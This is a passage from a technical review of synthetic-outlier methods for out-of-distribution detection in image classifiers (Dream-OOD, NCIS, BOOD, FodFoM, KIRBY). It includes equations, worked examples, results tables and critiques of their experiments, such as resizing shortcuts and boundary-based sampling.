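Here $x_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ added, $e_y$ is the token embedding of the class name, and $R$ is a penalty for moving away from $e_y$. The first term is the loss used to train the diffusion model, but the network's weights stay fixed and only $e$ changes. Rinon Gal and others had used a similar technique for personalised image generation, where a new vector represents one particular object.

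The algorithm that Doorenbos and colleagues give for each image is short:

1. Set $e = e_y$.
2. Draw 32 random noise levels and noise patterns, and add them to the image.
3. Let the diffusion model predict the noise, with $e$ as the condition, and compute the squared error.
4. Move $e$ a small step in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Stop after three such steps.

The algorithm never computes $R$, because starting at the class name and stopping early already keeps $e$ close to it. In Bayesian terms, the squared error corresponds to the likelihood of the image given $e$, and $R$ corresponds to a prior belief that $e$ lies near the class name.

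Early stopping acts like a prior, as a simple case shows. Suppose the loss along some direction is a parabola with curvature $h$, and the step size is $\eta$. After $n$ steps, $e$ has moved a fraction $1-(1-\eta h)^n$ of the way from $e_y$ to the minimum. With an explicit penalty $\frac{c}{2}\|e-e_y\|^2$, the best $e$ would be a fraction $h/(h+c)$ of the way there. Both fractions are large where the loss curves sharply and small where it is nearly flat. After three steps, for example, $e$ has moved 87.5% of the way in a direction with $\eta h = 0.5$, but only 3% in one with $\eta h = 0.01$. The vector therefore changes in directions where the image gives strong evidence and otherwise stays close to the values of the class name.

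The result is a cloud of vectors for each class, located where Stable Diffusion is likely to generate that class. Computing the vectors is slow: the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 took about 13 hours on eight A100 processors, or roughly 7.5 seconds of processor time per image. Doorenbos and colleagues found that using only a fraction of the images gives nearly the same detection performance.

### Learning the shape of a class

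The second remedy builds on an earlier method for data without class labels. *Learning Non-Linear Invariants for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) describes a dataset by its invariants, functions that have nearly the same value for every training example. For example, if the data lie close to a circle around the origin, the distance from the origin is an invariant, and a point at a different distance is probably an outlier. No linear function would work, because the data vary a lot in every direction.

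NCIS looks for $K$ invariants $g = (g_1, \dots, g_K)$ that are close to zero on the embeddings of each class:

$$\min_g \sum_i \|g(e_i, y_i)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \det(J J^\top) \neq 0 \text{ at every } e_i$$

$J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ with respect to $e$. Without the constraint, a function that returns zero for every input would be a perfect but useless solution. The constraint requires that every invariant respond to some change in $e$ and that none be redundant.

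A conditional volume-preserving network meets this constraint by design. It maps a vector of $D$ numbers to another vector of $D$ numbers, of which the first $K$ are the invariants and the rest describe the normal variation within the class. The network alternates between two kinds of layer. Rotation layers turn the whole space and shift it. Coupling layers split the vector into two parts, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and use one part to shift the other:

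$$(x_a,\, x_b) \;\mapsto\; \big(x_a + t(x_b, h(y)),\; x_b\big)$$

Here $t$ is a small neural network and $h(y)$ is a learned vector for the class, so a single network can learn a different shape for each class. The inverse is

$$(x_a,\, x_b) \;\mapsto\; \big(x_a - t(x_b, h(y)),\; x_b\big)$$

Since $x_b$ passes through unchanged, the inverse can compute the same shift and subtract it, however complicated $t$ is. Both kinds of layer preserve volume, so the network cannot make the invariants small by shrinking the whole space.

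Volume preservation still allows some shortcuts. A coupling layer between two rotations can shrink one axis tenfold and stretch another tenfold, which leaves the volume unchanged. The shrunken dimension could then look like an invariant even though it holds real variation. The earlier method discourages this with a second loss, which measures the distance between the original vector and the one obtained by setting the invariants to zero and running the network backwards. Setting a dimension that holds real variation to zero would make that distance large. The description of NCIS includes only the first loss.

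### A curved class in two dimensions

Suppose the embeddings of a class have two coordinates and lie near the parabola $e_2 = e_1^2$. A single coupling layer can straighten this class by using $e_1$ to shift $e_2$, with $t(e_1) = -e_1^2$. The new coordinates are $v_1 = e_2 - e_1^2$, which is the invariant, and $v_2 = e_1$:

| Embedding $(e_1, e_2)$ | Invariant $v_1$ | Position along the curve $v_2$ |
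|---|---|---|
| (−2, 4.1) | 0.1 | −2 |
| (−1, 0.9) | −0.1 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9) | −0.1 | 1 |
| (2, 4.1) | 0.1 | 2 |

A Gaussian fits the new coordinates well, with mean (0, 0) and a variance of 0.008 for $v_1$ and 2 for $v_2$. A Gaussian fitted to the original embeddings would have its centre, and so its highest density, at (0, 2), inside the U, where there are no data. In the new coordinates, that point is at $v_1 = 2$, about 22 standard deviations from the mean.

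To find outliers, NCIS draws candidates from the Gaussian and keeps only the unlikely ones, another case of rejection sampling. Unlikeliness depends on the squared distance from the mean, with each coordinate measured in standard deviations. Suppose the cutoff is 9:

- The candidate $v = (0.05, 0.5)$ has a squared distance of $0.05^2/0.008 + 0.5^2/2 = 0.44$. It is too typical, so NCIS rejects it.
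- The candidate $v = (0.3, 1.5)$ has a squared distance of $0.3^2/0.008 + 1.5^2/2 = 12.4$, so NCIS keeps it.

Running the coupling layer backwards gives $e_1 = 1.5$ and $e_2 = 0.3 + 1.5^2 = 2.55$. This point lies just above the parabola, which has a height of 2.25 there. Because the network preserves volume, each point has the same probability density before and after the mapping.

In the real system, the new vector then replaces the class name in a prompt, as in Dream-OOD.

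### Setting the difficulty of the outliers

NCIS adds a small number $\lambda$ to the variance of every coordinate, so the Gaussian for class $y$ has covariance $\Sigma_y + \lambda I$. This affects the invariants much more than the other coordinates. In the toy example, $\lambda = 0.08$ raises the variance of $v_1$ from 0.008 to 0.088, which more than triples its standard deviation, while the variance of $v_2$ rises only from 2 to 2.08. A larger $\lambda$ therefore pushes the outliers off the curve without moving them much further along it.

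On CIFAR-100, $\lambda$ is also needed because each class has too few training images to fit variation in all 768 dimensions. With 500 images, a class's covariance matrix can describe variation in at most 499 dimensions. The fitted variance is zero in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 269, so any variation there in the new vectors comes from $\lambda$.

Like Dream-OOD's neighbour filter, the rejection step probably has little effect in so many dimensions. The squared distance of a random draw from the mean averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39, so a draw three standard deviations above that average is only about 7% further from the mean than a typical one. The regulariser $\lambda$, by contrast, changes the scale of the draws' departures from the mean.

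Doorenbos and colleagues show that the pictures depart further from the class as $\lambda$ grows. On CIFAR-100, detection improves as $\lambda$ falls to about $10^{-6}$, then gets worse as the outliers become too similar to the training data. The main experiments use $10^{-5}$. The number of invariants, $K$, matters less. NCIS sets it to the number of principal components, counting from the weakest, that together explain less than $p$% of the variance in a class. The default is $p = 2$, and results are stable up to about $p = 10$.

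### Results

The table compares NCIS with the published results of Dream-OOD. All figures are percentages, and the rows for individual test sets give FPR95.

| ID data | Test set or measure | Dream-OOD | NCIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 58.75 | 14.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 70.85 | 8.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 24.25 | 21.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 46.60 | 7.9 |
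| CIFAR-100 | **Average FPR95** | 40.31 | 10.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | **Average AUROC** | 90.15 | 97.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | **ID accuracy** | 78.94 | 78.86 |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | 24.10 | 20.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | Places | 39.87 | 34.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN | 36.88 | 35.43 |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 53.99 | 44.83 |
| ImageNet-100 | **Average FPR95** | 38.76 | 33.89 |
| ImageNet-100 | **Average AUROC** | 92.02 | 93.32 |
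| ImageNet-100 | **ID accuracy** | 87.54 | 87.24 |

NCIS reduces average FPR95 by 29.5 points on CIFAR-100 but only 4.9 on ImageNet-100. The difference is clearest for scenes from the Places collection, where FPR95 falls from 71% to 9% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and from 40% to 35% with ImageNet-100. Better outliers alone would not obviously produce such a gap between the two datasets.

Doorenbos and colleagues attribute the gains to the quality of the outliers, on the grounds that they kept the training settings unchanged. However, at least one setting, the loss weight, differs. NCIS uses 1.0 throughout, while Du gives 2.5 for Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100.

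The NCIS outliers look closer to the known classes than Dream-OOD's. They include a leopard-print boot for the class "leopard" and a green clay hamster for "hamster", whereas many of the Dream-OOD images for CIFAR-100 look little like their class. The boot is plainly not a leopard, but it is debatable whether a clay hamster should count as an outlier.

Larger classifiers detect outliers better. With ImageNet-100 as the ID data, average FPR95 falls from 34.9% for ResNet-34 to 25.8% for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and 22.2% for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Most of the improvement comes from Textures, where FPR95 falls from 48.5% to about 18%. Doorenbos and colleagues do not report results for these larger networks trained without outliers, so how much NCIS contributes to the improvement is unknown.

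All of these test sets are far-OOD, but Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, also tested both systems on four near-OOD problems:

| Near-OOD problem | Dream-OOD AUROC | NCIS AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits in unfamiliar colours | 96.00 | 96.72 |
| Unfamiliar dog breeds | 79.00 | 99.35 |
| Defects in industrial products | 94.69 | 96.50 |
| Other eye diseases in retinal images | 73.35 | 75.29 |
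| Average | 85.76 | 91.97 |

NCIS does better on all four tests, but more than four fifths of its lead in the average comes from the dog test, which has only 100 ID images. Both systems do poorly on retinal images. As Doorenbos and colleagues acknowledge, Stable Diffusion's fixed image decoder can't produce realistic medical images, which is consistent with this result.

### What each component contributes

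Doorenbos and colleagues changed the components one at a time on CIFAR-100, using 6,400 outliers per run. "Linear invariants" means a Gaussian fitted directly to the embeddings, without the volume-preserving network. The resizing column gives the method used to shrink the generated images to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels.

| Resizing | Sampling | Embeddings | Average FPR95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
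| Nearest neighbour | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 48.8 | |
| Bilinear | NPOS | Dream-OOD | 33.5 | −15.3 |
| Bilinear | Linear invariants | Dream-OOD | 29.5 | −4.0 |
| Bilinear | Linear invariants | NCIS | 20.2 | −9.3 |
| Bilinear | Volume-preserving network | NCIS | 18.6 | −1.6 |
| Both, at random | Volume-preserving network | NCIS | 12.8 | −5.8 |

The new embeddings lower FPR95 by 9.3 points, which supports the main objection to Dream-OOD. The volume-preserving network, the most elaborate part of NCIS, lowers it by only 1.6 points, while the average FPR95 in the main CIFAR-100 experiment varies by 0.8 points between runs. So there is good evidence that the vectors should come from the diffusion model, but much weaker evidence that the classes have curved shapes that a Gaussian can't capture.

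The earlier work on invariants is consistent with this. Non-linear invariants beat linear ones by 10.6 points of AUROC on tabular data, but by much less on image features. Doorenbos and colleagues concluded that the invariants in image features are to some extent linear.

The two changes in resizing together account for 21.1 of the 36 points between the first row and the last. When both methods use bilinear resizing, NCIS still beats the Dream-OOD combination by 14.9 points (18.6% to 33.5%), so resizing explains only part of its advantage.

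### Detectors that learn traces of resizing

Stable Diffusion generates images of 512 by 512 pixels, so each pixel of a CIFAR-sized outlier replaces a block of 16 by 16. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one original pixel for each new one, which leaves jagged edges and fine noise. Bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels, which gives a smoother image. Both methods preserve the object, so the choice between them should hardly affect a detector that relied on the meaning of the images.

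To test this, Doorenbos and colleagues varied how the training outliers were resized and kept the resizing of the test images fixed, as in Dream-OOD's evaluation. Performance dropped sharply when the two methods did not match. In the ablation, switching from nearest-neighbour to bilinear resizing lowered FPR95 from 48.8% to 33.5% with the same embeddings and sampling method. They conclude that the detectors rely more on low-level image statistics, such as sharpness and fine noise, than on what the images show. Other researchers had found similar effects elsewhere in OOD detection, but this was the first demonstration for synthetic outliers.

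The classifier is probably using a shortcut. CIFAR-100 training images are already 32 by 32 pixels, so only the outliers carry traces of this particular resizing, and the classifier can use those traces to separate the two groups. The shortcut fails on test outliers with different traces, and the detector accepts them. When the traces match, the detector rejects test outliers partly because of how they were resized, so good results with matched resizing may overstate how well it would work on other images.

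The remedy is a form of data augmentation that randomly chooses between nearest-neighbour and bilinear resizing during training. No single resizing trace then marks all the outliers, so the classifier is more likely to use features that survive both methods. FPR95 falls from 18.6% with bilinear resizing alone to 12.8%, the best result in the ablation.

This reduces the dependence on one resizing method, but it doesn't prove that the detector relies on meaning. A classifier could learn both kinds of trace, since neither appears in the ID images, and one of them may still match the test images. Doorenbos and colleagues did not test the augmented detector on outliers resized by a third method, which would help settle the question. They also did not apply the augmentation to Dream-OOD's outliers, so it is unclear how much Dream-OOD would gain.

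The problem should be smaller for ImageNet-100, where the generated images need much less shrinking. This may help explain why NCIS improves much less there. Gao and colleagues also blame resizing for poor outliers on CIFAR-100 and got better average results with a diffusion model that generates smaller images.

Research on other tasks shows that neural networks can easily learn such traces. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) tested classifiers that identify which collection a photograph comes from. The researchers shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Classifiers trained on these differences were right 88% to 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for classifiers trained on the photographs themselves.

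*Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) reports a similar failure in a detector of AI-generated images. Only the real photographs in its training data had traces of shrinking, so shrinking a fake image made the detector much less likely to call it fake. Training on more closely matched real and fake images made detection more robust to resizing. A similar fix for synthetic outliers could give the ID images the same resizing traces, for example by enlarging them to 512 by 512 pixels and shrinking them again with the method used for the outliers.

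## BOOD: pushing features across the classifier's decision boundary

*BOOD* (Boundary-based Out-Of-Distribution data generation; Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) searches for outliers in the same text-conditioned latent space as Dream-OOD, whereas NCIS uses a different space. Dream-OOD picks vectors far from the training data, while BOOD picks vectors near a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes from one known class to another.

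The BOOD paper objects that Dream-OOD has no explicit link between low-likelihood regions and decision boundaries, so it cannot guarantee that its images lie on a boundary. For example, suppose leopard photographs cluster around 0° on a circle and tiger photographs around 53°, with the boundary halfway, at about 27°. An isolated leopard at −40° has a large k-NN distance and would make a good anchor for Dream-OOD, although it is 67° from the boundary. A leopard at 16° is only 11° from the boundary, but it may have many close neighbours and never become an anchor.

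Liao and colleagues cite *POEM* (2022), the study of outlier selection by Ming, Fan and Li that Du and colleagues also relied on, to show that boundaries matter. But *POEM* recommends outliers near the boundary between ID and OOD, which differs from a boundary between two known classes. The plain-language summary of *BOOD* also describes the generated images as lying just outside the training data, while the algorithm searches for boundaries between classes.

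### Counting steps to the boundary

BOOD trains its image encoder with the same loss as Dream-OOD, but with a temperature of 1 instead of 0.1. The encoder then doubles as a classifier. It compares an image's feature $z$ with the token embedding of every class name by cosine similarity and predicts the class with the best match. The search has four steps:

1. Push each training feature away from its correct class in small steps, and count the steps until the predicted class changes. Stop after 100 steps if it has not changed.
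2. Keep the 5% of features that needed the fewest steps.
3. Push each of these across the boundary in the same way, then continue for two more steps.
4. Put the resulting vector in the place of the class name in a prompt, and let Stable Diffusion v1.4 decode it.

Each push follows the formula

$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{z}\,\ell(f(z^{(k)}),\,y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct class, and $\ell$ is the classification loss. The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The sign function replaces each coordinate of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every coordinate of $z$ changes by the step size $\alpha = 0.015$. The technique comes from adversarial attacks, which are methods for finding the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer.

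On CIFAR-100, BOOD keeps the features of 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, or 5%. It generates 100,000 outliers from them, about 40 per feature, and the differences among those 40 come from the random noise at the start of the diffusion process. Liao and colleagues tried keeping 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the features, and found 5% best. They suggest that a smaller share limits variety and a larger one includes features too close to the middle of a class.

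### A leopard feature, step by step

Suppose the features have two dimensions, and the class-name embeddings are (1, 0) for leopard, (0.6, 0.8) for tiger and (−0.6, 0.8) for bus. A leopard photograph has the feature (0.96, 0.28). To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses dot products, a step size of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.1.

The gradient of the loss points away from "leopard" and towards the other two names. Both lie to the left of "leopard" and above it, so every step subtracts 0.05 from the first coordinate and adds 0.05 to the second:

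| Step | Feature | Match with leopard | Match with tiger | Probability of leopard | Probability of tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | (0.91, 0.33) | 0.91 | 0.81 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | (0.86, 0.38) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | (0.81, 0.43) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | (0.76, 0.48) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | (0.71, 0.53) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 20% | 80% |

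The probability of "bus" stays below 0.1% throughout. The prediction changes at step 3, so this feature has a distance of 3. If that distance is among the smallest 5%, BOOD continues to step 5 and decodes (0.71, 0.53).

That vector closely matches "tiger". Its cosine similarity is 0.96 with "tiger" and 0.80 with "leopard", the reverse of the starting values. If the diffusion model follows the vector, it will draw an ordinary tiger, and the picture will be labeled an outlier during training.

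Real features have 768 dimensions. The embeddings of 100 class names span at most 100 dimensions, so a vector can move in at least 668 others without changing which name fits best. The sign function causes some of this movement. If the gradient's coordinates are distributed roughly like Gaussian noise, a signed step covers about 80% of its length along the gradient and 60% at right angles to it. This sideways movement may carry some vectors away from all the known classes, although the method isn't designed to do that.

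### The size of a step

Changing each of 768 coordinates by 0.015 makes a step of length $0.015\times\sqrt{768} = 0.42$. This is large if the features have length 1, as the formulas in the paper imply. The boundaries of a cosine classifier all pass through the origin, so a feature of length 1 is at most 1 away from the nearest boundary. Each step would move a feature about 0.33 toward the boundary, so nearly every feature would cross within a few steps. Many features would then tie for the lowest step count, making the choice of the closest 5% partly arbitrary. The two extra steps would add 0.83, about the length of Dream-OOD's noise if its setting of 0.03 is a standard deviation.

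However, Liao and colleagues tried limits between 5 and 400 steps and concluded that most features need a fairly high limit to cross. That would make sense if the features were longer, as they would be if BOOD used the encoder's output before dividing it by its length. With features of length 20, a step would be only 2% of the length, the number of steps needed to cross would range over dozens of values, and two extra steps would overshoot only slightly. So whether BOOD's outliers are close to a boundary depends on the length of the features, which the paper leaves unclear.

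The step count is also only a rough measure of distance, partly because of the temperature. With cosine similarities, 100 classes and a temperature of 1, no class can have a probability above 7%, and the most similar rival class gets at most 7.4 times as much weight in the gradient as the least similar one. The push therefore moves a feature away from its own class and towards a blend of all the others, which may not be the shortest path to the decision boundary.

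A more exact measure was already available. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, give a formula for classifiers whose last layer is linear. If the predicted class has weights $w_a$ and bias $b_a$, the distance from $z$ to the surface where class $c$ scores equally well is

$$\frac{|(w_a - w_c)\cdot z + (b_a - b_c)|}{\|w_a - w_c\|}$$

The smallest of these values over all other classes is the exact distance to the nearest boundary. For the leopard feature above, it is $0.16/0.89 = 0.18$. BOOD's classifier also has linear boundaries, since it picks the class whose normalised embedding has the largest dot product with $z$. BOOD could therefore have ranked all the features by this distance, without ties or a step limit.

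### Class boundaries and the edge of the known

The worked example shows why pushing a feature across a class boundary may not produce an outlier. The classifier divides the whole feature space among the classes it knows, so a feature that leaves the leopard region has to enter the region of another class. Near the boundary between leopards and tigers, some features represent animals that look like both, while others resemble neither.

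*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction in general terms. A classifier can be unsure which known label fits an image that certainly belongs to one of the known classes, and it can be confident about an image from a class it has never seen. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives a simple example of the first case, a handwritten digit that looks partly like a 1 and partly like a 7. The image lies at a class boundary but is still a digit. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the predicted probabilities can be widely spread for both ambiguous ID images and OOD images, so their spread doesn't reliably distinguish the two.

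For the opposite case, Li and colleagues trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and tested it on dogs. The dog features overlapped heavily with the cat features, since the network had not been trained to tell the two apart. A detector based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Outliers taken from the boundary between cats and trucks would help little here, because the dog features lie among the cat features.

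There is also evidence on BOOD's side. Liu and Qin measured how far features lie from the class boundaries and found that ID features tend to be farther away than OOD features. This makes sense, since training moves images of known classes away from the boundaries and has no such effect on anything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) reports the same pattern for a small network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing:

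| Images | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (ID) | 5.86 | 0.62 | 2.69 | 7.49 |
| Clothing (OOD) | 4.77 | 0.82 | 1.99 | 6.66 |

If both sets of distances were normally distributed, a random digit would be farther from the boundary than a random piece of clothing about 86% of the time. This difference is useful for detection but much weaker than BOOD requires. The average clothing image lies at 81% of the average digit's distance, and the closest one is 1.99 from the boundary. Most of these OOD images are well inside the region the classifier assigns to some digit.

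Liu and Qin also found that features get farther from the decision boundaries as they move away from the average training feature. A very unusual image can therefore be farther from every boundary than a typical image from a known class. Their detector corrects for this by dividing the distance to the boundaries by the distance to the average feature, but BOOD's search has no such correction.

An older method avoids the problem by requiring the image to match none of the known classes. Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, used a GAN to generate images that are close to training examples but belong to no training class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the objective:

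$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; \|z - E(x)\|^2 + \log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(G(z))}\Big)$$

$E(x)$ is the vector of a training image, and $G(z)$ is the picture that the GAN makes from $z$. The first term keeps the new vector close to $E(x)$. The second is small only when the logits of all $K$ classes are low. If an image gets a logit of 2 for leopard and 8 for tiger, this term is 8.0, so the search continues. If both logits are −3, it is 0.1. BOOD would stop in the first case, because leopard is no longer the top class. Neal and colleagues also apply the classifier to the generated picture, whereas BOOD applies it only to the vector.

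As with Dream-OOD, the vector may not reliably predict what the image shows. Gao and colleagues object that even a small change to the vector can alter the image unpredictably. A vector that the classifier classifies as a tiger could therefore produce an image of a leopard, a tiger or something unknown, and only the last is a true outlier.

The energy score on its own tends to treat images that fit two known classes as ID, which is correct. For example, an image with logits of 5, 5 and 0 has an energy of −5.7, which is more typical of ID data than the −5.0 of an image with logits of 5, 0 and 0. If BOOD mislabels such images as outliers, the training loss raises their energy and teaches the detector to reject them.

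### Overshooting and classifier errors

Liao and colleagues mention part of this problem when they discuss how many extra steps to take beyond the boundary. They tried between 0 and 5, and 2 worked best. With too few, they write, the feature may not be far enough from the ID data, while too many "may force the feature to step into the ID region". As the number of steps grows, their example images gradually turn into another class or no longer belong to any known class.

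This account assumes that a feature enters a gap between the classes when it crosses the boundary and leaves the gap if it goes too far. Such a gap may exist in the data, but the classifier can't detect it, because it assigns every point on the far side to another known class. Two steps may put one feature in the gap and another in the middle of the next class, depending on how far apart the classes are. As future work, Liao and colleagues suggest a method that adapts the number of steps automatically.

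The BOOD paper also lists classifier error as a limitation. The classifier decides when a feature has crossed the boundary, but it learned from real images and may be wrong about the artificial features created by pushing. A wrong decision stops the push too early or too late, which produces poor outliers. The concern is reasonable, but a perfectly accurate classifier would not remove the deeper problem, because it would still have to choose one of the known classes.

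### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100

Liao and colleagues follow Dream-OOD's setup and compare BOOD with its published figures:

| ID data | Test set | Dream-OOD FPR95 | BOOD FPR95 | Dream-OOD AUROC | BOOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 58.75 | 5.42 | 87.01 | 98.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 70.85 | 40.55 | 79.94 | 90.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 24.25 | 2.06 | 95.23 | 99.25 |
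| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 1.10 | 0.22 | 99.73 | 99.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 46.60 | 5.10 | 88.82 | 98.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | **Average** | 40.31 | 10.67 | 90.15 | 97.42 |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | 24.10 | 18.33 | 96.10 | 96.74 |
| ImageNet-100 | Places | 39.87 | 33.33 | 93.11 | 94.08 |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN | 36.88 | 37.92 | 93.31 | 93.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 53.99 | 51.88 | 85.56 | 85.41 |
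| ImageNet-100 | **Average** | 38.76 | 35.37 | 92.02 | 92.44 |

On CIFAR-100, BOOD reduces average FPR95 by almost three quarters and does better on every test set. Most of its remaining errors are on Places365, where its FPR95 is 41%, compared with no more than 6% on each of the other four.

The gain on ImageNet-100 is only 3.4 points of FPR95 and 0.4 points of AUROC, and Dream-OOD's AUROC varies by about 0.4 points between runs. BOOD accepts slightly more of the SUN scenes than Dream-OOD does and has a slightly lower AUROC on Textures. It accepts 52% of the texture images, so it shares Dream-OOD's weakness on pictures without objects.

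Liao and colleagues do not compare BOOD with NCIS, which appeared the year before. The two methods have almost the same averages on CIFAR-100, but NCIS does much better on Places365 and BOOD does much better on LSUN. On ImageNet-100, NCIS does better on both averages.

Although the two searches are very different, they improve on Dream-OOD by nearly the same amount on CIFAR-100, and both improve on it much less on ImageNet-100. Part of the CIFAR-100 gain may therefore come from something other than the search. Resizing is one candidate, since it had a large effect in the NCIS experiments and Liao and colleagues do not describe their resizing method.

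The size of the classifier makes little difference on CIFAR-100:

| Classifier | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.83 | 97.74 | 78.11 |
| ResNet-34 | 10.67 | 97.42 | 78.03 |
| ResNet-50 | 11.23 | 96.89 | 79.68 |

The differences in FPR95 are smaller than the standard deviation across BOOD's runs (0.95 points). But all three networks belong to the same family, so the test does not show how well BOOD would work with a different design, such as a vision transformer.

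### Other ways to perturb the features

The comparison that bears most directly on the boundary idea keeps the latent space and changes how the features move. Liao and colleagues tried two alternatives on CIFAR-100:

| Perturbation | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Moving away from the class centre | 40.51 | 91.63 |
| Gaussian noise | 18.99 | 95.04 |
| BOOD | 10.67 | 97.42 |

Moving features away from the class centre makes them unlikely but doesn't take the other classes into account. This method does about as well as Dream-OOD, which supports the claim that low likelihood alone is a poor guide for generating outliers.

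However, Gaussian noise, which also ignores the boundaries, gives an FPR95 21 points lower than Dream-OOD's. That is 72% of BOOD's improvement, so the signed steps account for at most the remaining 8 points. Liao and colleagues do not report the amount of noise or how far they moved features from the class centres, so better settings might change the ranking.

BOOD depends heavily on which features it starts from. When Liao and colleagues pushed randomly chosen features across the boundary instead of features near it, FPR95 rose from 10.67% to 44.26%, worse than Dream-OOD. They explain that features near a boundary are more sensitive to perturbation. A feature from the middle of a class also has to be pushed farther, so it may pick up more of the sideways drift or end up in a region where the classifier performs badly. The push itself is necessary too, because detection collapses when the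 selected features are decoded unchanged.

These experiments show that BOOD's outliers are useful, but not whether many of them depict a neighbouring class. Accuracy on the known classes is close to Dream-OOD's, at 78.03% compared with 78.94% on CIFAR-100 and 87.92% compared with 87.54% on ImageNet-100. This is mildly reassuring, but accuracy measures only which label the classifier chooses, so a detector that had learned to reject tigers as outliers could still label them correctly.

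The high AUROC on CIFAR-100 is better evidence, since it would fall if the detector often rejected known images. However, the CIFAR-100 test sets are all far-OOD, and a detector can tell such images from most known objects even if some of its training outliers were mislabelled. On near-OOD images, BOOD's FPR95 is only about 2 points lower than Dream-OOD's. A more direct test would compare how often detectors trained with and without these outliers reject real images of the classes that the pushed features entered.

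## FodFoM and RODEO: describing the outliers in text

Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD all pick a point in a space of vectors, and users can't tell what it will look like until Stable Diffusion generates the image. Words give more control over the subject, since a user who wants something close to a screw can ask for a nail. But in Du and colleagues' comparison, prompts using just the names of other classes produced the weakest outliers.

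FodFoM and RODEO tie their prompts more closely to the training data. FodFoM starts from captions of the training images. RODEO looks up words close to each class name, then redraws real training images to match those words.

### FodFoM: shifted captions

*FodFoM* (2024) describes a system that combines several ready-made models. Three of them make the first kind of outlier: BLIP-2, which writes captions for images; CLIP, which maps images and texts into one vector space where matching pairs lie close together; and Stable Diffusion. The process has four steps:

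1. BLIP-2 captions a training image, and FodFoM combines the caption with a prompt that names the class.
2. CLIP's text encoder turns this description into an embedding.
3. FodFoM shifts the embedding, with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.00015, to get a description that is similar to the ID ones but distinct from them.
4. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the shifted embedding.

The caption for a leopard photograph might mention a spotted cat, a branch and evening light. The class name includes none of this detail, which helps explain why adding noise to class-name embeddings produced weaker outliers than Dream-OOD's.

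*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) gives some independent support for using captions. It tested generated images as ordinary training data and, for some models, found a large gap between images prompted with captions and those prompted with class names. It recommends varied, detailed prompts for recent models.

Still, as with Dream-OOD's vectors, a shifted embedding may decode into an ordinary leopard.

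### Backgrounds without their objects

FodFoM makes its second kind of outlier by editing training photographs, without an image generator. GroundingDINO, an object detector that takes a text description of what to look for, finds the known object in a photograph. FodFoM then blurs that object and keeps the rest of the photograph.

Such images are useful because classifiers often rely on backgrounds. In *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and showed it photographs from CIFAR-100. The classifier labeled pictures of the sea as ships with an average confidence of about 0.6, and mountains as airplanes with about 0.4. Confidence spread evenly over the ten classes would be 0.1 for each.

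Kim and colleagues' own method, KIRBY, is a forerunner of FodFoM's method of making background images. It finds the regions that most influenced the classifier's decision, erases them, and fills the holes with colours from the surrounding pixels. A small extra network then learns to separate these images from the originals, using the existing classifier's features. Kim and colleagues added the steps one at a time and measured the average AUROC after each addition.

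| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random region erased | 95.16 | 88.10 | 83.35 |
| Influential region erased | 95.30 | 88.81 | 84.28 |
| Influential region erased and filled in | 96.33 | 90.07 | 87.76 |
| The same, with background crops | 97.03 | 92.31 | 89.50 |

Erasing the right region instead of a random one adds less than a point. Filling the hole adds up to 3.5 points, probably because the network can otherwise recognize outliers by the empty hole alone. In the last row, half of the outliers, chosen at random, are replaced with a patch of the same photograph taken as far as possible from the filled region. Kim and colleagues added this step to compensate for traces that the filling leaves behind, and on CIFAR-100 it helps more than the filling does.

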